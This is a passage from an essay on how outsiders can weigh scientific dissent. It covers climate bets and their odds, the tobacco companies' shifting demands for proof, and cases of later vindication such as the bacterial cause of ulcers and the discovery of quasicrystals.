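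More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers, submitted a rebuttal of over 400 pages on 2 September. They said the five authors had cited selectively and misrepresented other people's research. Dissenters could answer that the majority would have objected to anything the five wrote, so the number of signatures adds little. Some individual charges are easier to weigh. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, complained that the five had used a single figure from the supplement to his 2019 paper to cast doubt on climate models, when the paper's main finding was that past models had predicted warming well. A layperson can check in the paper whether he is right about what it found.

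Meanwhile the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued in a federal court in Massachusetts under a 1972 law that requires government advisory committees to meet in public and have a fair balance of views. Wright dissolved the group in early September, before it had produced a final version. On 30 January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law in setting up the group. The ruling concerned procedure and did not decide whether the authors were right about the climate.

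Two weeks later the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the endangerment finding anyway. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address climate change, and said it was not relying on the five authors' report. Environmental and health groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, where the agency's case depends mostly on how the judges read the statute.

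## Willingness to make testable predictions and to bet

Besides checking a scientist's publication record to see how other specialists judged their past work, an outsider can ask what the scientist expects to happen, by when, and what result would count as being wrong. A layperson who can't judge a theory about clouds or sunspots can still look up the global temperature ten years later, as in Goldman's eclipse example.

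Agreeing to test a prediction is evidence that a scientist is sincere and confident, but accuracy has to be judged by the result. Two Russian solar physicists who bet $10,000 in 2005 that the world would get cooler seemed sincere, but they were wrong. Refusing to bet doesn't show that a scientist is wrong, either.

Immanuel Kant, in a passage quoted in *Prediction market*, called betting the usual touchstone of firm belief, and remarked that some people turn out to be sure enough to bet one ducat but not ten. The economist Bryan Caplan went further on Econlib (2016), calling intellectuals who won't bet on their beliefs frauds and phonies. The bets made and refused in the climate disputes show that Kant's view was more accurate than Caplan's.

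### Reading belief from odds

Suppose a bettor wins W if an event happens and loses L if it doesn't. If the bettor thinks the event has probability p, the bet is worth taking when

p × W > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (W + L)

| Odds in the bettor's favour | Worth taking if the bettor's probability is above |
|---|---|
| Even money | 50% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 50 to 1 | 2% |

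This calculation holds only if the bettor expects the loser to pay and doesn't mind the risk. It also shows why the side a person takes can be misleading about what they expect. In June 2014 Caplan (2014) agreed to bet that the average temperature of 2015–2029 would be no more than 0.05 °C above that of 2000–2014. He had already said in Bet On It's *Bauman Climate Bet Bleg* that he expected to lose and would have refused even money, though his side of the bet made him look like someone who expected warming to stop. He bet because he thought climate experts were too sure of themselves, and the odds made that opinion worth backing.

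### Lindzen's terms

In November 2004 *Reason*, an American magazine, reported that Richard Lindzen was willing to bet that the world would be cooler in 20 years. James Annan, a British climate modeller then working in Japan, wrote to him to arrange the bet. Lindzen wanted odds of 50 to 1. According to Live Science's *Gambling on Global Warming Goes Mainstream*, Annan would have paid $10,000 if temperatures fell and received $200 if they rose. At those odds, Lindzen would expect to profit if he thought the chance of cooling was above 200 / 10,200, or just under 2 per cent.

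Lindzen told Annan that the magazine had quoted him out of context. According to Reason's *Betting on Climate Change*, he put the odds at "about 50-50" and said he would be tempted to bet if anyone gave warming much higher odds. The reporter's notes matched the original article, but the reporter accepted having misheard. Someone who really thought cooling had an even chance could have expected to gain $4,900 on average by risking $200 at 50 to 1.

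Annan (2005), in *Betting on climate change*, argued that Lindzen's demand implied a chance of cooling of about 2 per cent, lower than Annan's rough estimate of 10 per cent. Annan started from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's forecast of about 0.3 °C of warming over 20 years, then allowed 5 per cent for forecast errors and natural variation and another 5 per cent for a large, badly timed volcanic eruption.

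But people often open a negotiation by asking for more than they would accept. Annan's list of people who had refused to bet in June 2005 included Galina Mashnich, one of the Russian physicists, but by August she had agreed terms with him. Lindzen had also said he was looking for someone so certain of warming that they would offer a bargain. Annan wasn't that certain. At his own figure of 10 per cent, he would have lost $820 on average, so he was right to turn the bet down.

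Lindzen's second offer is better evidence of what he believed. He would win $10,000 if the world warmed by less than 0.2 °C in 20 years, and Annan would win $5,000 if it warmed by more than 0.4 °C. Anything in between would cancel the bet. On Annan's reading of the panel's forecast, each man had about a 29 per cent chance of winning, so Annan had no reason to risk twice as much as Lindzen. If Lindzen had expected no warming on average, with the same margin of uncertainty, he would have put his own chance of winning at about 87 per cent and Annan's at about 1 per cent. He could then have offered Annan the 2 to 1 odds, instead of asking for them, and still expected to make more than $4,000.

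The terms fit someone who expected modest warming, and *Reason* noted that Lindzen had said elsewhere that the world could warm by 1 °C in a century, or about 0.2 °C in 20 years. That position is respectable, but it doesn't make warming and cooling equally likely. Annan countered with a bet in which the payment would depend on the loser's error, measured in hundredths of a degree. Lindzen asked how anyone could measure the global temperature so precisely, and the talks ended. The year 2024, twenty years after the article, was roughly 0.7 °C warmer than 2004, so Lindzen would have lost either bet.

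Other sceptics who said cooling was as likely as warming had better offers available. Annan's *betting update* (2005) reports that two of his allies were offering odds of 7 to 3 and 3 to 1 against cooling. Anyone who gave cooling more than a 30 per cent chance should have found both bets attractive, but by that September nobody had accepted either.

### Six bets on the temperature

Some sceptics did bet, and these are the best-documented cases:

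| Bet on warming | Bet against | Terms | Stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Hansen | Hugh Ellsaesser | A new record year within three years of 1989 | $100 | Hansen won in 1990, and Ellsaesser paid in January 1991 |
| James Annan | Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev | 2012–2017 warmer than 1998–2003 | $10,000 | Annan won, but they have not paid |
| James Annan | David Whitehouse | A new record year by the end of 2011 | £100 | Whitehouse won, and Annan paid |
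| Chris Hope | Ian Plimer and Alan Rudge | 2015 warmer than 2008 | £1,000 with each | Hope won and collected |
| Rob Honeycutt, Dana Nuccitelli and others | Pierre Gosselin and his readers | 2011–2020 warmer than 2001–2010 | Pledges to charity | Honeycutt's side won, and Gosselin and some others paid |
| Zeke Hausfather | Joe Bastardi | Any year 0.1 °C above or below the 2001–2010 average | One dinner per year | Bastardi owed four or five dinners by early 2021 |

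Those who bet on warming won five of the six bets. But all six were about whether the same upward trend would continue, so the five wins are closer to one successful forecast than to five independent ones.

Annan gave the Russians, Mashnich and Bashkirtsev, favourable terms, because the six-year baseline began with 1998, which a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had made exceptionally hot. They expected the temperature to fall as the sun's output fell. According to *Climate bets* (2018), the baseline period averaged 0.30 °C above the 1971–2000 mean and the second period averaged 0.55 °C above it. Every year from 2012 on was warmer than the baseline average.

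Hope, a climate economist, challenged sceptics to a bet at their conference in Cambridge in about 2011. Plimer and Rudge accepted, betting that 2015 would be cooler than 2008. *A climate scientist and economist made big bucks betting on global warming* (dana1981, 2016) points out that this was a poor bet, because 2008 had been the coolest year since 2000. Hope then made the opposite bet with Annan, so that across all his bets he stood to win £1,334 if 2015 was warmer than 2008 and £1,333 if it was cooler. (Hope described Annan's odds as 4 to 1, but the sums imply about 5 to 1.) Because he would make almost the same profit either way, his final position was no evidence of what he expected the climate to do. Annan's bet was evidence that he expected a warmer year, since he would lose more than £3,000 if 2015 was cooler and gain only £666 if it was warmer.

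Annan lost to Whitehouse, an astrophysicist and former BBC science editor, in a bet that the BBC radio programme *More or Less* set up in 2008. Skeptical Science's *Lessons from the Whitehouse-Annan Wager* reports that Annan had put the chance of a new temperature record at 87.5 per cent. A well-calibrated forecaster would still lose one in eight such bets, so the loss is only weak evidence against his judgement. It is weaker still because the bet used HadCRUT3, a dataset that left out much of the fast-warming Arctic. In the two other main surface records, 2005 had already beaten 1998 before they bet. Whitehouse won fairly on the agreed terms, but he presented the result as support for the view that warming had stopped. *How the BBC's More or Less confused the realities of climate change* (Hunt, 2012) reports that when the BBC asked if he would go double or quits, he would agree only on stiffer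 terms, with the other side needing more than one record year, each well above the line of the previous decade.

An outsider who uses bets only to expose sceptics will miss that the people most worried about climate change have lost bets too. *Don't climate bet against the house* (Schmidt 2021) describes how William Connolley, a former contributor to the same website, repeatedly won money from people who expected Arctic sea ice to collapse. Connolley mostly assumed that summer ice would go on shrinking at its recent rate, while his opponents extrapolated from a few dramatic years. He and two partners, one of them Annan, also won a bet against Joe Romm, a prominent climate campaigner, over how soon the Arctic Ocean would be essentially free of ice. Romm had not paid by February 2021.

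### Collecting the money

Annan announced in October 2018 that he had won his bet against the Russians, but they didn't pay. Annan said in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (Waldman, 2018) that Bashkirtsev instead wanted a new $100,000 bet over another eight years. In *climate modeller wins $10,000 wager against Solar physicists*, Layzej relays a second-hand account of a Russian newspaper interview in which Bashkirtsev admitted losing but thought that warming was slowing and that it made more sense to settle in 2025. The world set new temperature records in 2023 and 2024.

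Annan had known from the start that he might not collect, but he hoped the physicists valued their reputations more than the money. Schmidt concludes that casual bets can't separate sincere claims from rhetoric when some people don't mind being known for not paying. A third party can solve this by holding the money. The Long Bets Foundation, for example, takes both stakes in advance and gives the total to the winner's chosen charity.

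A long bet can also outlast a bettor. Two Swedish bettors split a 20-year bet on the warming trend into four five-year stages with rising stakes, and each had won one stage when one of them died. In an online exchange about a possible bet, Annan once suggested a contract that would bind both bettors' estates.

### Noise and datasets

A bet has to run long enough for the trend to show through natural variation. Annan calculated that single years varied by about 0.09 °C around a warming trend of about 0.17 °C per decade, so the difference between two single years varied by about 0.13 °C (1.41 × 0.09). Even with steady warming, a year had about a 10 per cent chance of being cooler than the year a decade before. Comparing five-year averages cut the variation in the difference to about 0.06 °C and the chance of a misleading result to less than 1 per cent.

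Luboš Motl, a physicist who rejected the consensus, offered to bet on cooling at 8 to 1 in his favour, but only if the bet compared two single years a decade apart. At those odds he needed about an 11 per cent chance of winning to break even. That was close to his chance under the mainstream forecast, so offering the bet didn't commit him to disagreeing with climate scientists.

Longer bets depend much less on chance. DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) cites a study in a Royal Society journal which found that anyone betting against warming over any 15-year period from 1970 onwards would have lost. *A Climate Bet Impossible to Lose* (Honeycutt, 2021) found no decade in the satellite record that was cooler than the one before it.

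The two sides also need to agree on whose measurements to use and how to handle revisions. If they name a dataset but not a version, the loser can blame a revision for the result. Honeycutt and Gosselin used the average of two satellite records, one of them run by the sceptics John Christy and Roy Spencer, so that Gosselin's side would trust it. During the decade both groups revised their methods, which shifted the figures by about 0.05 °C. The revisions didn't affect the result, but they could have decided a closer bet.

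In *Global Cooling-Wanna Bet?*, Rahmstorf, Mann and colleagues (2008) set unusually careful terms for two bets. They offered to stake €2,500 against each of two forecasts by Noel Keenlyside and colleagues, German climate scientists who accepted global warming but predicted in *Nature* that it would pause. The bets used the forecasters' own dataset and dates. A large volcanic eruption or meteorite impact would cancel them, and a neutral referee, such as the director of the centre that produced the data, would decide whether an event was large enough.

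### A scoring rule that favours one side

In 2007 J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the Wharton School, challenged Al Gore to a ten-year, $20,000 bet. Armstrong would forecast no change in temperature, Gore could pick any climate model, and the forecasts with the smaller errors would win. Gore declined. Armstrong still scored a hypothetical version of the bet, using 3 °C of warming per century as Gore's forecast.

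Caplan pointed out in Bet On It's *Climate Bet Details* that Armstrong could win even if 49 per cent of the predicted warming took place. Assigning Gore a higher forecast therefore allowed the world to warm more without Armstrong losing. As Schmidt notes, the intergovernmental panel's forecasts at the time were much closer to 0.2 °C per decade than to 0.3. Armstrong's contest also gave every month equal weight, including the early ones, when the two forecasts were almost the same.

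The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version that scores whole years. Suppose the world warmed by exactly 0.2 °C per decade, and single years varied around that trend by Annan's 0.09 °C:

| Year of the bet | Forecast given to Gore | Actual trend | Chance that "no change" is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.03 °C | +0.02 °C | 48% |
| 5 | +0.15 °C | +0.10 °C | 39% |
| 10 | +0.30 °C | +0.20 °C | 29% |

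Even if the panel were exactly right, "no change" would win nearly half the time at first and more than a quarter of the time at the end. Armstrong reports in *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming* that his "no change" forecast was more accurate in 40 of the first 60 months. After ten years he claimed a moral victory. According to calculations by the climate blog HotWhopper (2018), the satellite record he was using showed warming of about 4.5 °C per century over those ten years, faster than the forecast he had assigned to Gore.

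Armstrong was open about the rule, telling Caplan in Bet On It's *Armstrong Answers* that the bet was about the size of the errors and not about direction. He had put his own chance of winning at slightly under 70 per cent. But anyone who heard only that "no change" had won would have been misled about what the temperature did. His original proposal was stranger still, because "no change" meant the most recent year's temperature and he would have made new forecasts every January, so his forecast would have risen along with the temperature.

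The terms of a bet can also favour the other side. Mark Boslough, a physicist, offered $25,000 each year to anyone who would bet that the average land temperature of the latest 30 years would not set a record. Under the terms he explains in HuffPost, each new year replaces the one from 30 years earlier, so an average already at its peak sets another record if the new year is warmer than the one it replaces. In his 2018 challenge, 2018 would replace 1988. Nobody accepted, and Boslough concluded that the people he was challenging knew the scientists were right. Their refusal suggests that they expected 2018 to be warmer than 1988, but someone could expect that and still think the warming was natural or harmless.

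### Good reasons to refuse

Rahmstorf and colleagues offered Keenlyside and his colleagues bets, and warned that a refusal would raise doubts about how much faith the forecasters had in their own work. The forecasters ignored the bets, but they had already published a numerical prediction with dates in a leading journal, where everyone could see if it failed. RealClimate's *So how did that global cooling bet work out?* (2010) found that the world had warmed by 0.07 °C over the first period, where they had predicted cooling of 0.06 °C. One of the forecasters, Mojib Latif, then told a German newspaper that he would be the last to deny it if the forecast was still wrong by 2015. They had been willing to be tested without the bet, which would have added only money and some embarrassment.

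Losing a bet would embarrass some people more than others. One reader objected that, whatever the odds, the forecasters would suffer more from losing than they would gain by winning. A well-known scientist who loses to a blogger makes the news, while the blogger has little to lose. People also differ in how much they dislike risk, and some object to gambling on principle. A spokesman for Gore said that Gore simply did not wish to take part in a financial wager. If refusing to bet were proof of bad faith, it would count against Gore as much as against the sceptics.

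Sometimes the terms of a bet are out of date. In December 1998 the sceptical newsletter *World Climate Report* proposed a bet on the temperature trend from 1998 to 2007. When Annan tried to take it up in 2005, Chip Knappenberger, who wrote for the newsletter, replied that Annan was asking to join at half-time on the odds set before the game. He offered an even-money bet instead, which he would win if the world warmed by 0.25 °C per decade or less over the next 20 years and lose if it warmed by 0.40 °C or more. But the panel expected only 0.1 to 0.2 °C per decade in the near term, so a mainstream scientist would have wanted Knappenberger's side. Two people may fail to find a bet because they agree about the next 20 years and disagree about the following 80, or about what governments should do.

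Refusing a bet means more if the speaker proposed it. Layzej reports in *Mainstream Scientists Cashing In On Climate Wagers* that Joe Bastardi, a weather forecaster, and Maurice Newman, an Australian businessman, both offered bets against warming and withdrew them once someone accepted. Neither could claim that betting was beneath him or that his opponent had set unfair terms, though an outsider would still need to check that the person accepting hadn't changed the terms.

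Accepting a bet can also be weak evidence. A £1,000 loss is small for someone who earns far more from speaking and consulting, and a sponsor can cover it. In principle, a company could bet heavily against a danger it privately expected if appearing confident delayed regulation by a year or two. A bet is strong evidence only if the stake is large compared with what the speaker gains from being believed, and an outsider needs to know about the speaker's funding to judge that.

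### Winning for the wrong reason

Gosselin admitted that he had lost, and then bet $100 on the next decade being cooler. He said that ocean cycles had happened to favour the other side. This excuse is poor, because he and his readers had expected those same cycles to bring cooling. But he was right that the temperature alone doesn't show what caused the warming. Someone who believed the oceans would release heat for another decade could have bet on Honeycutt's side and won.

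The Russians' bet was a better test of causes, because they expected a weaker sun to cool the world while greenhouse gases were expected to warm it. A bet on the temperature of the stratosphere would be better still, because a brighter sun should warm it, whereas more carbon dioxide cools it. A bet can help identify a cause only if the competing explanations predict different measurements, and a layperson may need an expert's help to find a measurement on which they differ.

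### Promises to stop selling cigarettes

No comparable bets are known from the tobacco dispute, although someone could have proposed one. If smoking caused lung cancer, quitting should have made people less likely to die of it, but it should have made little difference if, as Ronald Fisher suspected, the same genes inclined people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Over the next decade many British doctors stopped smoking, and lung cancer deaths fell among doctors while rising among British men in general.

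The cigarette companies instead made promises, several of which the historian Robert Proctor collected in *Why ban the sale of cigarettes?* (2013). In March 1954 George Weissman of Philip Morris said the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought or knowledge that it was selling a harmful product. James Bowling, a company vice president, said much the same in 1972. In 1997 the chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified under oath that if cigarettes were ever shown to cause cancer he would probably shut the company down at once.

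These promises carried enormous stakes but, unlike a proper bet, had no agreed standard of proof, date or referee. The companies decided for themselves whether the condition had been met, and because they would lose everything by admitting that it had, there was reason to expect that they never would.

The tobacco companies kept changing the proof they asked for. In 1954 the Frank Statement's sponsors questioned both the mouse experiments and the statistics. As studies that followed large numbers of smokers confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer, the industry replied that statistics could never prove a cause and that laboratory evidence was missing. In 1970 the American Cancer Society announced that beagles had developed lung tumours after researchers made them smoke through tubes in their windpipes. The Tobacco Institute disputed the findings. Company spokesmen said that nobody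 had identified the harmful ingredient or explained how it worked. In 1996 researchers reported in *Science* that a chemical formed from cigarette smoke damages a cancer-preventing gene at the points where that gene is often mutated in lung tumours. The following year Bible was still saying what he would do if the link were proven.

Each of these demands was reasonable on its own. Scientists do want to know how a cause works, and an honest sceptic may ask for an animal experiment. But an honest sceptic should be able to say beforehand which result would be enough, and should become less doubtful when it arrives. An outsider in 1970 could have learned from old newspapers, without any leaked memos, what the companies had asked for in the 1950s and that they hadn't changed their conclusion since.

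In October 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical and scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, while continuing to sell cigarettes.

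## Later vindication and past accuracy

Unlike a bet, most dissent has no agreed date for settling it, so outsiders have to wait for enough evidence to show whether the dissenter was right. Vindication here means later evidence that a dissenter's specific claim was right, for roughly the reasons they gave. This excludes vague claims and lucky guesses, which are poor evidence of someone's judgment.

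Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against paying for the LIGO detector. LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, confirming his view that an instrument on Earth could do so. But hardly any physicist believes his claim that his own metal bars had already detected them.

Copernicus is a less obvious case. Miller argues that he speculated correctly but did not know that the earth goes round the sun. Copernicus wrongly thought the planets moved in perfect circles and smaller circles upon those circles, and he couldn't explain why the earth seems to stand still. His theory also implied that the stars should appear to shift as the earth moves, but nobody could see this. The shift is real but was too small to measure before the nineteenth century. Miller doesn't credit Copernicus's opponents with knowledge either, because the Church kept people from exploring alternatives.

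### Ulcers and quasicrystals

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. Most specialists blamed ulcers on acid. Researchers had earlier considered a bacterial cause but abandoned the idea prematurely in the mid-twentieth century, according to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021).

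*Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard 1997) describes how Warren and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, went on to take samples from 100 patients in 1982. Separate departments recorded the ulcers and the bacteria, and nobody saw the combined results until a statistician had all the data. All 13 patients with ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, had the bacterium. Marshall and Warren wrote in *The Lancet* that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, and Marshall looked for evidence that could. In 1984 he swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but he took an antibiotic before an ulcer could form.

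From 1985 to 1987 he and his colleagues ran a trial on 100 patients who had both the bacterium and a duodenal ulcer. They assigned treatments at random, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew the laboratory findings. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92 per cent of the patients who were free of the bacterium and 61 per cent of those who still had it. Because these groups were defined by whether the bacterium was gone, not by treatment, the result is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of treatments. But other teams found in similar trials that antibiotics cured ulcers and stopped them coming back. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, whose members had not taken sides, recommended antimicrobial drugs for infected ulcer patients.

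Marshall did meet ridicule, and an Australian society of gastroenterologists turned down his 1983 paper, but the popular story of blind specialists ridiculing a genius leaves out the state of the evidence. Thagard calls the evidence in the mid-1980s that bacteria caused ulcers "meager." Marshall himself, quoted in the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*, didn't think gastroenterologists were going to accept a revolution on the strength of 13 patients from Perth. It was reasonable for a doctor to doubt him in 1984 and believe him in 1994.

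Dan Shechtman also first looked for an ordinary explanation. On 8 April 1982, at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), he fired electrons through an alloy of aluminium and manganese. The pattern looked the same after a tenth of a turn, which the accepted laws of crystals ruled out. Twins, which are ordinary crystals fused at different angles, can produce a similar pattern. According to NIST's *The Nobel Moment*, Shechtman spent the afternoon trying to find twins so that he could forget about the pattern. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* reports that he ruled them out with a beam only 20 nanometres wide, which was too narrow to take in several twins but still gave the whole pattern.

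One journal rejected Shechtman's first paper, and a shorter one came out in November 1984. The International Union of Crystallography also wanted X-ray measurements, which required larger samples. French and Japanese researchers produced these samples in 1987, and in 1991 a committee of the union presented a new definition of a crystal that covered his material. By contrast, when the cigarette companies got the additional proof they had asked for, they asked for something else.

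Marshall and Shechtman both produced new observations, told other people how to repeat them, and tested the explanations their critics preferred. The cigarette companies had far more money than Marshall, a trainee doctor in Perth, but spent little of it on public tests that might have settled the question. R.J. Reynolds had a laboratory where scientists exposed animals to smoke, but closed it abruptly in 1970. An outsider could have noticed this difference in conduct years before anyone knew who was right.

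### What became of the doubts about smoking

Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes lead people to smoke and to get lung cancer. This was a serious hypothesis, and part of it turned out to be true. In 2008 several teams reported that variants on chromosome 15, near genes for the receptors that nicotine acts on, are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. Each copy of a risk variant raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30 per cent.

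This is far too small an effect to do what Fisher needed. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and other American researchers had worked out how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of cancer by k. If a share s of smokers and a smaller share n of non-smokers carry it, the cancer rate among smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers is

(1 + (k − 1)s) / (1 + (k − 1)n)

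However large k is, this ratio can never exceed s / n. Smokers in the studies of the time had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, so to explain the difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 12 per cent of non-smokers carried it, more than 100 per cent of smokers would have to. The chromosome 15 variants are only slightly more common in smokers than in other people.

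Identical twins provide a more direct test, because they share their genes. Researchers who pooled Nordic twin registers reported in 2017 that when one identical twin smoked and the other didn't, the smoker was about five times as likely to get lung cancer. Fisher was therefore wrong that genes explain why smokers get more lung cancer, though he was right that genes affect smoking.

Joseph Berkson's general point, that studying only hospital patients can create false associations, has held up better, and researchers confirmed it with real survey data in the 1970s. But by the mid-1950s researchers had also followed large numbers of people outside hospital to see who died, and had found the same link between smoking and lung cancer. Berkson then objected that smokers in these studies died more often of so many different diseases that something was probably wrong with the data. His suspicion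 was sensible, but smoking does cause many diseases.

No comparable part of Hans Eysenck's claim that personality explains much of the link between smoking and cancer has held up. A study that followed nearly 60,000 Swedes and Finns for up to 30 years, using a questionnaire Eysenck had designed, found no association between personality and the overall risk of cancer. Since the King's College enquiry, journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. Like Marshall, Eysenck produced new data while in the minority, but other researchers could reproduce only Marshall's results.

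### The satellites and the iris

Both errors that other scientists found in John Christy and Roy Spencer's satellite record had hidden some of the warming. In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel calculated that correcting for the satellites' loss of height changed a cooling of 0.05 °C per decade into a warming of 0.07 °C. Christy and Spencer accepted the correction but made other adjustments that offset part of it. In 2005 Wentz and Carl Mears found the time-of-day error, and fixing it raised the trend from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade. Christy and Spencer's current record shows roughly 0.15 °C per decade since 1979, compared with about 0.2 °C in most others.

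Christy and Spencer's satellite record was a real contribution, and others could find its errors because they had published their methods and results. Sceptics used the record to claim that satellites contradicted the warming measured on the ground, but most of the apparent contradiction disappeared once other people had checked the calculations.

Richard Lindzen's "iris" hypothesis is closer to a partial success. In 2001 he and two colleagues estimated that high tropical cloud shrinks by about 22 per cent for each degree of surface warming, enough to more than cancel the effects that amplify warming in climate models. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change included a cooling effect from shrinking high cloud, which it estimated at about 0.15 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with zero well within the margin of error. It estimated that clouds as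 a whole have a warming effect of about 0.4 watts per square metre for each degree.

Fisher and Lindzen both pointed to an effect that may well exist, but greatly overestimated it. Their admirers can fairly say they were partly right, but in a dispute over risk the specific claim is usually about the size of the effect. A gene that adds 30 per cent to the odds of lung cancer matters little to a smoker whose habit has multiplied the risk by nine or more.

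### Who gets remembered

People who defend a dissenter often point out that Galileo was laughed at too, but we remember Galileo because he was right. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 scientists reject the consensus in their fields and 20 of them prove correct. If later generations remember 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the other 980, then three quarters of the remembered dissenters were right, compared with 2 per cent of all the dissenters.

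Even famous stories of vindicated dissent tend to be exaggerated. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten entries on a popular list of ridiculed scientists who triumphed. Two fitted the story, and two more partly fitted it. One of the clear cases was the geologist J Harlen Bretz, who endured decades of scorn for saying that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington. Christian Doppler was supposedly opposed for twenty years, but others confirmed his effect within a few years and he became head of a physics institute in Vienna. Francis Crick and James Watson were on the list even though its compiler admitted that nobody had ridiculed them. Scientists who had met resistance waited perhaps ten years on average for recognition, and very rarely as long as thirty. This was a blogger's check using short biographies, and the list's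 compiler disputed it. It also covered only people already known to have been right, so it can't be used to estimate how often dissenters are right.

Measuring how often dissenters turn out to be right would require listing them before the answers were known and then following all of them. No such study seems to exist. The nearest evidence concerns how often established views are overturned. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that no claim has ever been overturned once at least 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a fact. This is encouraging but hard to test, because hardly anyone polled scientists in the past. Historians have to guess which old beliefs would have met that threshold, already knowing which ones failed.

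Medical practice has a worse record. Vinay Prasad and colleagues looked at ten years of articles in a leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40 per cent), the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. Researchers probably choose to test practices that someone already doubts, so the figure for all of medicine should be lower. The two findings are compatible, since doctors often adopt a treatment long before 95 per cent of them would call its benefit a fact.

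Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* argues that scientific fields rarely reverse their views completely, except when they are young, small and just starting to test their assumptions, or when the question has become political. In a large, old field, people with minority views usually work alongside everyone else, and opinion shifts toward them gradually. A dissenter who invokes Galileo should therefore have to show that the field resembles seventeenth-century astronomy in some relevant way.

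### When the warning comes from the minority

In the tobacco and climate disputes the dissenters mostly played down the risk, but dissenters can also be the ones warning of it. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. Lidia Morawska, a specialist in airborne particles, organised a group of scientists and ventilation engineers who told the organisation that small particles could carry the virus much further than it assumed. In August its advisers still thought the evidence weak. It acknowledged airborne spread in some places only in December 2021. This counts as vindication because Morawska's group had made a specific claim based on what its members knew about how particles travel.

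A warning can also go unheeded without anyone disputing it. Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958 and soon found that it was rising every year. His record is now one of the foundations of climate science. But Marx, Haunschild and colleagues (2017) found in *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* that other scientists seldom cited his 1960 paper on the subject before the 2000s. By January 2017, only 182 papers in a major index had cited it. The measurements nearly stopped in 1963 for lack of money, and funding agencies repeatedly tried to stop supporting them because the work looked routine.

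Marx and colleagues suggest three reasons why Keeling's work was rarely cited at first. The northern hemisphere was cooling slightly when he started, which made warming hard to take seriously. Steady monitoring attracts less credit than new ideas. And scientists may have mentioned the "Keeling curve" by name without citing the paper. The first reason is easy to overstate, because a later survey of climate papers from 1965 to 1979 found 44 that pointed toward warming and only 7 that pointed toward cooling. The third can't explain the early neglect, since Marx and colleagues found no books that used the phrase before 1987. An outsider in 1970 who judged Keeling's work by its citations would have badly underrated its importance.

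### A good record on another question

Vindication usually comes too late to help with the decision at hand. Marshall and Warren waited ten years for the American panel, and anyone with an ulcer in 1985 had to choose a treatment without its conclusions. Once a dissenter has been proved right, outsiders no longer need the marker to judge the original dispute, so in practice they use it to decide whether to trust the same person about something else.

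Past accuracy can be a poor guide to whether an expert is right, as Linus Pauling's case shows. He had won two Nobel prizes, one of them for chemistry, and had done pioneering work on the structure of crystals. It would be hard to find a better or more relevant record. Yet he wrongly insisted until he died in 1994 that Shechtman's quasicrystals were twinned crystals, and he proposed ever more elaborate arrangements of them.

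A single spectacular success can be a bad sign. Suppose 100 economists forecast the economy each year. Ten always predict a crash. The other 90 are careful, and each catches about one crash in ten. When a crash comes, all ten pessimists will have predicted it, along with about nine of the careful forecasters, so more than half of those who got it right will be people who predict a crash every year. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang derived this kind of result from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), and found that it fitted laboratory experiments and real economic forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who had big successes by going against the consensus performed worst over the long run. Scientists who reject every consensus, or who warn of disaster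 every year, will sometimes be vindicated too, so an outsider needs to count their misses as well.

### How early luck spreads

Huang, in *Track Records*, tests whether a complete and accurate record of everyone's forecasts would solve these problems, using a computer model in which scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates on the result. Some update with more random error than others, so they differ in skill. They can all see exactly how well everyone has predicted the tosses so far. In the main version, scientists also move part of the way toward the average opinion of those with the best records. The most selective scientists listen only to the top 5 per cent, and the least selective to the top half.

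Huang ran each version 600 times, with 100 rounds per run, and measured how accurate the scientists' beliefs were and whether the most consulted scientists were the most accurate.

| Version | Whom scientists consult | Accuracy of beliefs | Are the most recognised scientists the most accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nobody, though they rank one another | Better than in the main version | Increasingly, as records lengthen |
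| Main version | Those with the best records, from the start | Worse than if they consulted nobody | Much less than in the baseline |
| More patience | Those with the best records, from round 51 | Improves greatly once they start consulting | As much as in the baseline at first, then less |
| Less monopoly | Half choose by record and half at random | Slightly better than in the main version | More than in the main version |

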